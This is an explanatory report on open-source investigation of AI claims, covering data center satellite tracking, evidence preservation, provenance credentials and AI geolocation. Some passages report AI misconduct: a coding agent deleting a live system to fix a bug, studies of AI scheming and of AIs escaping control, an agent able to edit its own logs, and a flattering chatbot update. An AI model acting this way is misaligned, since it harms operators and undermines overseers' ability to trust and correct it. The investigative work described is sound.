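# Open-source investigation methods for verifying AI incidents and compliance claims

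## What open-source investigation is and which claims about AI it can test

Open-source investigation is research using material that anyone can lawfully observe, request or buy, such as satellite images, social media posts, building permits and stock-market filings. Reporters and human rights researchers developed most of its methods while checking claims about wars. Other researchers now apply the same methods to AI companies, for example to ask whether a cluster of AI training chips at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, was as large in January 2026 as Elon Musk said. That month, Musk announced the launch of the cluster, Colossus 2, as the first in the industry to reach a gigawatt. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, Musk added that the figure would rise to 1.5 gigawatts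 by April.

Outsiders could find out without entering the building. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site through dated satellite images, drone pictures and company disclosures. Its *Colossus 2* page puts the site's IT power, the electrical power available to the computers alone, at 239 MW on 13 January, 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. Tom's Hardware, also citing satellite imagery, reported 350 MW of cooling capacity against the claimed gigawatt. SpaceX, whose AI arm now owns the chips, later stated in a filing to US securities regulators that the first cluster at the site had about 210 MW of "compute power" and the second 220 MW, a total of 430 MW, which is also below a gigawatt. Musk may have been counting cooling and other overheads, which IT power excludes, but they do not explain the fourfold gap between his claim and Epoch AI's January figure. Epoch AI's estimate is not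 fully independent of the filing, though, because the group uses the filing to work out which chips were installed when.

### What counts as open

The definition above follows the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. Open sources include satellite images that anyone can buy, but not databases sold only to the police. Freedom-of-information requests to a state agency also count, because the agency has a legal duty to answer everyone in the same way. Asking a company to hand over its records does not count. Neither does questioning someone online, because the Protocol classes whatever an investigator learns by communicating with other internet users as closed. Hacked and leaked files that have reached the public internet are technically open, but law or ethics may still bar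 an investigator from using them.

The term "open-source investigation" is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse, although investigators often use such software.

Open-source investigation is closely related to open-source intelligence, or OSINT. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center use "open-source intelligence" only for public information that officials gather to inform decisions, usually military or political ones, and "investigation" for the gathering of facts and evidence. Many writers call both OSINT. Both are more clearly distinct from secret intelligence. *Signals in the Noise*, a study by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, covers only methods that need no covert collection. They note that intercepting a company's internal messages or tapping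 a cloud provider's traffic would be work for a different kind of institution with different legal powers.

### From Syria to the Berkeley Protocol

Governments were mining foreign radio broadcasts and newspapers for intelligence by the middle of the twentieth century. Smartphones and social media increased the amount of material and let amateurs work on it. Eliot Higgins, an independent British blogger, told Human Rights Watch (2019) that he began writing as a hobby around February 2012. He soon turned to videos from the Syrian war. Writing as Brown Moses, he compared footage of chemical attacks with Google Earth and Street View, according to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Reuters Institute says his other early findings included the Syrian air force's use of cluster munitions and improvised "barrel bombs", and Saudi Arabia's smuggling of arms to opposition groups through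 Jordan.

Higgins launched the website Bellingcat in July 2014. Two days later a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine. By November Bellingcat had concluded that a Russian Buk launcher fired it. The finding drew on satellite images from Google, photographs and videos that witnesses had put online, and posts by Russian soldiers on the social network VK (The Drum, 2016). The group eventually traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd air defence brigade. Higgins has called the case a catalyst for the whole field. As Bellingcat's founder he may overrate its influence, but newsrooms did take up the techniques. By the time of Eurozine's *We aren't telling you what we think*, an interview with Higgins, geolocation (using what a picture shows to work out where it was taken) had become a staple of journalism.

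As open-source investigation became popular, the people using it made mistakes. In 2014 a video titled "Syrian Hero Boy" spread around the world. It shows a boy under gunfire who seems to fall, then gets up and drags a girl to safety. A Norwegian filmmaker had staged it in Malta. Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman, who helped coordinate the Berkeley Protocol, write in Articles of War's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations* that one BBC reporter could not place the scene in Aleppo but was sure it was somewhere in Syria. Many of the reporters who declined to run the video had no proof that it was false, but held back because they could not establish who made it.

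The Protocol, published in December 2020 after consultations with more than 150 experts, was meant to make that kind of caution standard. It was written with courts in mind, where a prosecutor must usually show that a file is authentic and account for everyone who has handled it. Public material matters to international investigators because they often start years late, may be unable to enter the country, and have no police powers if they get in. Someone investigating an AI company from outside is in much the same position.

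The Protocol's authors divide the work into six phases, which investigators may go through many times in one case:

- In the inquiry phase, investigators search for material in a planned way and keep watching sources that have already proved useful.
- Preliminary assessment means deciding whether an item is relevant, plausible, safe to download and likely to disappear, before taking a copy.
- Collection is the capture of the item, ideally in its original format and with its web address, page code and surrounding context.
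- Preservation keeps the item unaltered and retrievable, under rules that later matter if anyone disputes it.
- For verification, investigators examine the source, the file itself and what the file shows, and ask whether the three fit together.
- Analysis is the step from verified items to findings, and it exposes the gaps that send investigators back to searching.

Gisela Pérez de Acha, who taught open-source reporting at Berkeley, argues in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* that it is fair to expect a formal chain of custody from a war crimes investigator but not from a reporter with a deadline. Pérez de Acha is stricter than many practitioners in treating open-source findings as leads that still need confirming on the ground. In 2017 Bellingcat located an execution site partly from what looked like bloodstains in a satellite image. Someone would have had to find a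 witness or test the stains to know that they were blood.

### Satellite images

Much of the work on data centers depends on satellite images, and their most important property is resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters, while commercial images commonly reach 50 or 30 centimeters. One Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as 400 pixels at 50 centimeters, or about 1,100 at 30.

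The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes which data center features are visible at different image resolutions. At 10 meters, an analyst can make out cleared land, a new road or the outline of a large hall. Identifying electrical substations, backup generators and large cooling tower fans requires a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, and the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally show up clearly only in images finer than 30 centimeters.

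These satellites carry electro-optical sensors, which record reflected sunlight and so can't image the ground through cloud or at night. Sentinel-2 passes over most land about every five days, but sharp images are much rarer. Land clearing for Colossus 2, one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, began in February 2025, and Epoch AI's page lists five high-resolution images of the site, the latest from 23 June 2026. Anyone can browse older images for free in Google Earth Pro, but investigators usually have to buy a recent image of a chosen place from a company such as Airbus, Planet Labs or Vantor. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A monthly image of one square kilometer would therefore cost roughly $180 to several thousand dollars a year, which a newspaper or a small research group can afford.

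### Three kinds of claim and the traces they leave

The amount of evidence available to outsiders varies between claims about AI. It is greatest for claims about construction, because a large data center occupies many hectares, takes a year or more to build and needs substations and cooling equipment that stand in the open. Construction also produces documents. Pablo Jiménez Arandia, who investigated data centers in Chile, Mexico and Spain, told Beiser in *Behind the Story* that local communities in Chile had become experts on the industry by reading the hundreds or thousands of pages that each project generates. By comparing a permit with a picture of the site, people can check whether a company is obeying the permit's terms, as they did with xAI's gas turbines in Memphis.

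The Federation of American Scientists' study examines one such claim in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building a 100 MW data center. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 a press release reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel framing appears to have been nearing completion only around August. The images suggest that the April claim was premature. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", and the 3 April image is 18 days older than the press release. However, a company could hardly finish the foundations and frame of a 100,000-square-meter building in 18 days, and the August image removes most of the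 remaining doubt.

Investigators can check claims about wartime strikes on data centers as they would for any other building. In July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures to support their claim that they had hit two Amazon data centers in Bahrain. Bloomberg obtained Sentinel-2 satellite images that also appear to show damage at both sites (Dellinger, 2026, *Satellite Images Suggest Iran Really Did Blow up Amazon's Data Centers*). These independent images support the claim that missiles hit the buildings, but they are too coarse to support the Iranian military's further claim that it had destroyed them.

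The method has gaps even for construction. Satellite images don't show which chips are in a finished hall, or how many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to enforce rules on large AI projects, warns that a data center would be hard to find through public sources if its owner had carefully hidden it, for example underwater.

AI incidents, events in which an AI system is implicated in actual or near harm, leave different traces: logs, the records of whoever suffered the harm, and sometimes changes to a public website or service. Bollinger and colleagues cite a case from December 2025, in which Amazon Web Services had given a routine bug to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. By their account, the agent decided it was most efficient to delete the live system and rebuild it, and a 13-hour outage followed. Customers can notice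 an outage, but they cannot tell from it whether a person or a program ordered the deletion, because the service fails the same way in both cases. The operator's logs would show which it was, but outsiders cannot see them. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most informative traces are also closed to outsiders.

When a street is bombed, residents with no tie to the attacker film it, a satellite can photograph it the following week, and the crater and fragments may indicate which weapon was used. An AI incident, by contrast, may have no bystanders, and the party with the best record of it often has the most to lose from publishing that record.

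Users release some of this evidence themselves. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts of exchanges with AI systems that people had posted on X. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its users or developers did not intend, and for related behavior such as ignoring direct instructions. After scoring the reports and removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. This collection extends well beyond existing incident databases, which rely heavily on news stories and so tend to miss technical failures in which nobody dies. The sample is also biased, since it contains only what users noticed, found striking and chose to post. Many of the transcripts are screenshots, which are easy to fake.

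Safety practices leave mostly documents, such as policies, test reports and risk assessments. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left material about an unannounced model, Claude Mythos Preview, in an unsecured data store, and the company's internal risk assessment became public weeks before the model did. Bollinger and colleagues count this as a success for basic open-source methods. Pérez de Acha might not, since the first rule in the PITG essay prohibits hacking even where access is technically open. A leaked document has a clear advantage for investigators over a published report because the company did not write it for outsiders. The leaked assessment can show that Anthropic had assessed the model's risks and what the assessors concluded, but it cannot show on its own whether staff ran every test as described.

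This is also the biggest difference between investigating safety practices and investigating a bombed street. The main source is the company under examination, and ten news articles that repeat its report still count as one source. A skipped test leaves no physical trace, so a company that skipped it can look the same from outside as one that ran it and kept the results private. Employees would know which happened, but interviewing them is closed-source work under the Protocol's definition.

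## Preserving evidence and recording where it came from

Public evidence can disappear before anyone has checked it. Users delete posts, platforms take down graphic videos, and companies edit their policy pages. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, advises that if investigators expect an item to disappear, they should immediately save the most reliable version they know of and look for a better one afterwards. Investigators may have to show, perhaps years later, where they got their copy and that it has not changed.

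### Capturing and storing an item

The Protocol's minimum for preserving a web page that may end up in court is the page's address, its HTML source code, and a full-page image with the date and time. The source code is the text from which a browser builds the page, and it can contain information that the browser doesn't display. For an investigator's internal notes, a screenshot may be enough.

The Protocol recommends saving related material where possible, including embedded pictures and videos as separate files, their metadata, and the comments around them. Metadata are data about a file, such as its upload time or the place where a phone took a photograph. If an executive announces a data center's size in a social media post, for example, the replies are worth saving because the executive may correct the figure there. Investigators should also record who made the capture, from which IP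 address, under what assumed identity if any, and at what time by an accurate clock.

The investigator then computes a hash of each file, stores the originals where nobody will edit them, and analyzes only duplicates. Information technology experts recommend keeping at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. Because disks decay, someone should periodically recompute the hashes of a random sample of files and check that they still match.

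### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since an investigator first computed its hash, but not that the file was genuine at that point. Suppose a user claims that a chatbot replied "hello", and an investigator saves the reply as a text file containing only those five letters. The file's SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. If someone later capitalizes the first letter, the hash will begin 185f8db3, and anyone who compares the two hashes will notice the change. But if the chatbot had really replied "goodbye", and the user typed "hello" before handing the text over,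 the investigator's hash would still begin 2cf24dba.

A mismatched hash does not prove forgery. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing an image or converting it to another format changes its hash even if the picture looks identical. Two captures of the same web page a minute apart also often have different hashes, because advertisements and counters change the page's code.

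### Timestamps and chain of custody

An investigator who keeps the only record of a file's hash could alter the file and compute a new hash. An independent timestamp rules this out. The investigator sends the hash to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and digitally signs both. The service makes the signature with a secret key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The service never receives the file, so the evidence stays confidential. Investigators can also record the hash in a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite, such as the Bitcoin blockchain.

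A timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain moment. It does not show how much older the file is, or that a company published the text on a saved page. The investigator could have edited the page before computing the hash. A copy that someone else made at about the same time, such as one in a public web archive, is better evidence of publication.

From then on, the investigator keeps a chain of custody, the record of who held the item, when, and what they did to it. According to PILPG's *Chain of Custody*, a guide for people who document human rights abuses, the record should include where the item was at every stage, the name of everyone who handled it, and why they did. Investigators used to attach a paper form to each piece of evidence. A digital log might instead show that a researcher downloaded a video at 14:05 and a colleague received a copy for analysis at 16:20. If both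 people compute the file's hash and the results match, they can show that the file did not change on the way.

### Tracing a file back to its first upload

Hashes and logs protect an item only after the investigator has found it. To learn its earlier history, the investigator starts with a repost and works backwards. Reverse image search finds other pages with the same picture, or with a still frame from the same video. Usernames, watermarks and phrases from the caption can lead to more copies. The investigator compares their dates and looks for a version that is longer, sharper or less tightly cropped, because copies tend to lose material with each repost. The investigator then examines the account behind the earliest copy, for example to see whether its other posts fit someone living where the picture was supposedly taken.

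The date something becomes popular can be misleading about when it was first posted. According to Articles of War, the staged "Syrian Hero Boy" video attracted little attention on YouTube for three months, until its uploaders gave it that title. A search limited to the days when it was spreading would have missed the original upload.

The earliest copy of a picture found in a search may not be the first. The original may no longer be online, or someone may have emailed the picture to the person who posted it. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center therefore prefer the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

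Platforms often re-encode uploads, which makes them harder to trace. The original metadata, such as the camera model, time of capture and coordinates, may be lost, and any metadata that remain may describe the new file. The new file also has a different hash, so investigators cannot use hashes to match it to the original. Usually they can only ask the photographer for the original file, which takes the inquiry beyond open sources, or work out the time and place from the picture itself.

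### Signing provenance into the file

An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is trying to keep this history attached to the file. Its standard defines Content Credentials, blocks of signed metadata about how someone made and edited a picture, video or other file. The first consumer camera to add them was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing software and several AI image generators add them too. The process has four steps:

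1. The camera or program writes statements about the file, such as which device took it or which AI system generated it, and computes hashes of the file and of the statements.
2. It signs them with a secret key. A certificate, issued by a certificate authority, links the key to the company behind the camera or program.
3. It may add a timestamp from a separate authority.
4. A reader opens the file in a checking tool, which recomputes the hashes, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA (2025) keeps one such list for signers and another for timestamp services.

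If someone has changed the protected part of the file, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. A successful check shows which company's key signed the statements, but not whether they are true. Anthropic's page *Check if content is made with Claude* explains that a credential from the company's Claude models shows only that Claude was involved in producing the file, not whether Claude created the content. Someone could therefore pass a genuine photograph through an AI tool and cite the credential as proof that the photograph is fake.

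Credentials are little help with text copied out of a chat. Anthropic watermarks the text Claude writes with a hidden pattern in the wording, but its detector is in private preview and open only to eligible organizations. OpenAI offers the public a checker for images and audio.

### How credentials get lost or forged

The most common failure is that the credential disappears. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had a valid credential, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. Investigators can also lose the credential by downloading a video carelessly. A tester at The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the credential, while right-clicking and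 choosing "Save as" produced a video without it.

Platforms can read a credential and show users a label even if they then remove the data, but they do so unreliably. In a first audit by the publication Indicator, five platforms correctly labeled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images or videos. Every platform except Instagram had improved by the second audit, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% and Instagram labeled only 15 of 105. Some of the files may never have had a credential, since Meta did not appear to add any to its own generator's output. A missing credential is therefore not evidence that a picture is real or fake.

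People have also obtained valid signatures on false pictures. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple exposure mode and used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, the signature failed, as it should.

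*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's checker still accepted the camera's signature on an AI image. Another approved tool rejected the signature, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. C2PA had made the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

Their analysis, published in April 2026, turned up other weaknesses:

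- An attacker can replace the timestamp on a credential without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data outside the protected part of the file, so that people can remove them for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and an approved tool displayed it without a warning.
- A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

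The Arizona result is awkward for the standard's backers because C2PA promises that content signed with certificates from its older, interim trust list will always count as valid under the old rules, provided the certificate was valid at the time of signing. That promise may not cover the Arizona picture, but either way an investigator can't assume that a file will still pass validation when a case reaches court.

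In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating.

Adoption has continued during 2026. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January and announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Golaszewski and colleagues object that C2PA's product certification program, launched in late 2025, relies largely on what companies report about themselves. They say version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. A valid credential can still be a useful lead, since it names a device or company whose involvement the investigator can try to confirm by other means.

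Apple (2026) has built a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The camera sensor signs the picture data immediately after capture, before other software on the phone can alter it. Apple also supplies one timestamp from before the photograph and one from after, which establish the earliest and latest times it could have been taken. An ordinary timestamp can't establish both. But developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that someone could take a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake picture.

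### Saving company pages, chats and agent logs

Credentials are of little use for web pages and text, which make up much of the evidence about AI. The basic procedure of capturing, hashing, timestamping and logging evidence still works, with some additions.

A company can rewrite a policy page without changing its address, so an investigator should save the page on a regular schedule and on the day of any relevant announcement, and note its version number or effective date. Other researchers will later need these copies to compare versions of a safety policy.

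Developers describe a model's abilities, tests and limits in a model card, which is often a PDF. Downloading the PDF is better than printing it from a browser, because printing creates a new file with new metadata. The page that links to the PDF is also worth saving, because the company can put a revised PDF at the same address. Model cards on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, have a revision history, so the investigator can record the identifier of the exact revision.

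Chats need more care. A language model's reply depends on all the text the model receives, including text that a screenshot leaves out. A user might ask a chatbot to play a villain and then post only the villain's threats. To make later checking possible, the investigator should save:

- the model's full name and version, and the app or programming interface through which the user reached it;
- the date and time of every message, with the time zone;
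- the full conversation from the first message, including attached files;
- the settings, including any custom instructions, memory of earlier chats, web search and other tools, and, for programming interfaces, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are;
- the share link, if the service offers one, and a saved copy of the page it leads to.

A share link is stronger evidence than a screenshot because the page comes from the company's servers, so the transcript is harder to forge. But the user can delete the link at any time, and the shared page may leave out custom instructions and memory.

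With these details, another investigator can send the same messages and see whether the model behaves the same way. Because replies are partly random, this may take many attempts. It also requires the same model, which may no longer be available. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so an undated transcript could come from before, during or after the update.

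Companies also retire models, and they can change the hidden instructions or filters around a model without announcing it. Developers can often request a dated version of a model through a programming interface, but companies eventually retire those versions too. If a second investigator fails to reproduce a reply, the transcript may be false, or the system may have changed. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their parameters. An investigator can store the model, compute its hash and rerun it years later.

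An AI agent's log records the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and the results it received. The investigator should ask for the original file, not screenshots, along with the version of the agent software, the permissions the agent had and the state of any code it changed. Logs often contain passwords and personal data, so the investigator should make any redactions on a copy and keep the unaltered original under restricted access.

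A hash computed when an outsider receives a log can't reveal edits that the operator made earlier. An operator who wants outsiders to trust the log can include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone then changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash, and timestamps that an outside party had periodically issued for the original hashes would expose that. An AI agent with enough access could alter its own log, so the operator should also keep a copy where the agent can't write to it.

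### The limits of public web archives

People may doubt an investigator's own copy, so an independent archive is valuable. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which has saved web pages since 1996. But it captures a page only at intervals, so it can miss a sentence that a company publishes and removes between two captures. It also generally can't reach pages behind a login, which rules out most chats.

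Website owners can also refuse access, and more of them are doing so because they fear AI companies will copy their articles from the archive. Lozo (2026), citing Wired, reported in April that 241 sites, including those of 23 news organizations, were blocking the archive's crawler. By June, 340 local news outlets were blocking it (Bode, 2026). Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes a milder approach at the Guardian, which filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's address search but leaves its homepages and topic pages. This is a loss for people investigating AI incidents, many of which first become public through the news. An AI company could block the crawler from its policy pages in the same way.

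An archive's operator can also tamper with its contents. The English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to archive.today, a service unrelated to the Internet Archive. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that evidence emerged on 18 February 2026 that the site's operator had altered some stored pages. The operator had replaced one of their own aliases with the name of a blogger whose site archive.today was attacking. Two days later, Wikipedia's editors agreed to remove the links. One editor objected that this was the only known case of tampering and that the circumstances were unusual, but outsiders can't tell whether the operator has changed other pages. An investigator who had downloaded an archived page and timestamped its hash could at least prove what it contained on that date. A second copy in an unrelated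 archive would add protection.

### What courts require

PILPG explains that international judges may admit evidence with gaps in its chain of custody, but tend to give it less weight. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, among others, considered how people had collected the evidence, how neutral and how close to the events those people were, and whether other sources agreed. The Rwanda tribunal accepted recordings of radio announcements calling for the apprehension of Tutsis after an expert and two other witnesses described what people did in response. The International Criminal Court requires metadata with each digital item, including its source, original author and recipient, and its chain of custody in chronological order.

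US Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires a party to offer enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a digital copy matches its source, usually by comparing hashes, instead of testifying in court. The other side can still argue that the source was false or that hearsay rules exclude it.

Authorship is likely to be the hardest thing to prove about AI evidence. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that proof of authorship was of the greatest importance in deciding how much weight to give a document. The user can testify that a chat took place, but may be suing the company. The company's server records would usually be better evidence, but an open-source investigator, unlike a court, cannot order the company to produce them.

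## Finding where a picture was taken and locating undisclosed data centers

Geolocation works in the same way whether the picture shows a bombed street, a construction site or a new server hall. It has four steps:

1. List everything in the picture that could narrow the location, such as writing, road markings, roof shapes, plants and the outline of hills.
2. Use the list to choose a country, and then a region.
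3. Compare the picture with satellite and street-level images of the region, looking for a place where fixed objects stand in the same positions relative to each other.
4. Look for anything in the picture that doesn't fit that place.

Identifying the region where a picture was taken requires knowing which features are common in which places. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a geolocation test with top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from Google Street View. The reigning world champion, Radu Casapu, explained how to place one rural road. A distant house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which could mean northern Portugal or Galicia, in northwestern Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. That leaves Galicia, which covers almost 30,000 square kilometers,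 so an investigator would still have to do most of the work of finding the exact location.

Matching the relative positions of objects narrows the search much further, because many towns have a church and a chimney but few have them in the same arrangement. If the chimney appears directly behind the church tower, the photographer stood somewhere on the line that runs through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the photographer stood close to where the lines cross. SPOT, a tool that DW Innovation tested, can help find candidate locations. It turns a written description of a scene into a search of OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and links the results to Street View.

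### A beach in the Netherlands

One of Bellingcat's test photographs illustrates the risk of skipping the last step. It shows a hotel on a beach, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. Bellingcat gave it to a range of AI models, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that most of the older ones correctly identified the country as the Netherlands. Many then used the wheel to narrow the location to Scheveningen, a seaside town that has one.

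Scheveningen was a sensible candidate, but its wheel stands on a pier, and the one in the photograph is among dunes. An investigator who checked this detail would reject the town and look along the coast for another resort with a large hotel on the beach. The photograph was taken in Noordwijk, less than 20 kilometers away. Bellingcat knew the location because the picture came from its own staff's holidays.

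Someone without that knowledge could confirm Noordwijk by matching the hotel's windows and roofline to street-level images, and then checking the hotel's position relative to the dunes. The Ferris wheel would be weaker evidence because operators can take it down, so a satellite image of Noordwijk without a wheel would not rule the town out.

### How accurate AI models are

AI models have improved quickly but unevenly at finding where a picture was taken. When Bellingcat tried two chatbots in 2023, Microsoft's Bing imitated investigators' steps but could not locate images on its own, according to GIJN. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests on 25 holiday photographs from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, beat most of the other models.

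Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with newer models. It dropped five photographs it had already published, leaving 20. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, with 10 for a correct and specific place such as a neighborhood or trail. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to name Noordwijk. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn, and GPT-5's "Thinking" mode put one city street in the wrong country. With only 20 photographs, small differences between models mean little, but investigators can't assume that a newer model is better.

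In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The accompanying chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, covers 6,000 photographs and compares the models' median error with that of human GeoGuessr players in a 2024 study. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

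A benchmark published in November 2026 compares models with some of the best human players. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models an offline copy of Street View in which they could turn, zoom and move for up to 40 steps, without web search. The tasks include 42 rounds from the finals of GeoGuessr's world championship. A guess scores

S = 5,000 × e^(−10d/D)

where d is the error in kilometers and D is 14,917 km for the world map. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

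The comparison is approximate. Players had one minute per round, while models could take 40 steps. But players could place their guess on a map, and models had to state coordinates from memory. Counting only the better of two human guesses also overstates how accurate a single expert would be.

The formula also barely penalizes errors that matter to investigators. A guess 10 km from the right place loses only 33 of 5,000 points, and a guess 1 km away loses about 3. A high score shows that a model can find the region, which may not be enough to identify a data center, since two owned by different companies may stand on the same road. The benchmark's other tasks are closer to that problem, and models did worse on them. When asked to name the street, city, state or country, the best models were right 62.5% of the time. The best result was 35% on tasks that required finding, reading or counting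 objects out of view of the starting point. Mao and colleagues examined the failures of four models and found that poor navigation was the most common cause.

Some low scores occur because models decline to guess. In 45.7% of the championship attempts, the model scored zero, mostly because it ran out of steps or declined to guess. On a separate set of locations, Grok 4.3 often declined but averaged 4,419 points when it answered, more than some models that always answered. Declining is a mistake in the game, where any guess scores more than zero, but an investigator would rather have no answer than a confident wrong one.

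The Georgia Tech researchers found that models are almost as good as the best players at geolocation but struggle to explain their reasoning. This is a serious weakness for evidence, because other people need to be able to check each step. In tests on news photographs, Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* also found that when a model got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

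An investigator can sensibly use a model to suggest candidate locations, then match the fixed objects and look for contradictions without it. Investigators should also consider that other people can use these models, so publishing a witness's photograph may reveal where the witness lives. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification and tracking among the risks.

### Searching for an unannounced site

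An investigator looking for an unannounced data center has to search an area without a picture of the building. Buying sharp images of the whole area is rarely practical. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the usual price range, one image of Madison County, Mississippi (about 1,900 square kilometers) would cost about $28,000, and one of the whole United States would cost more than $100 million. Investigators therefore need a lead to narrow the area, and they do as much as they can with free images.

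Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group found a set of Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi. The group learned from a New York Times report that Amazon had data centers in the state, and then found out that some were in this county. The researchers scanned much of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. A sharper image of the buildings matched one of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

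This worked because Amazon had used a recognizable design. A matching design is weaker evidence than a matched photograph, because two companies could use the same design, while two places rarely share the same arrangement of buildings. A permit or land record with the owner's name would strengthen the identification. Epoch AI also turns to documents when searching images fails, using AI tools to look for a more precise address. Sometimes it finds sites by accident, as when researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

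The Federation of American Scientists concludes in its study that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. The Mississippi case is consistent with this, since Epoch AI already knew the county and the company.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall is a very large building with a flat, often pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI relies on a combination of three features:

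- **Cooling equipment outside the building.** AI chips give off so much heat that rows of rectangular units with fans on top usually surround the hall or cover its roof. Counting the units also allows a rough estimate of the site's power.
- **Rows of backup generators.** These are usually diesel machines in long boxes, evenly spaced along the side of the hall. They may have exhaust stacks, but they don't have the fans that cooling units have.
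- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open gray lot full of transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building of its own.

Any single sign of a data center can mislead. Hospitals also have backup generators, factories also have substations, and a substation beside a data hall may serve neighboring buildings. The Federation of American Scientists considers a building more likely to be a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around it.

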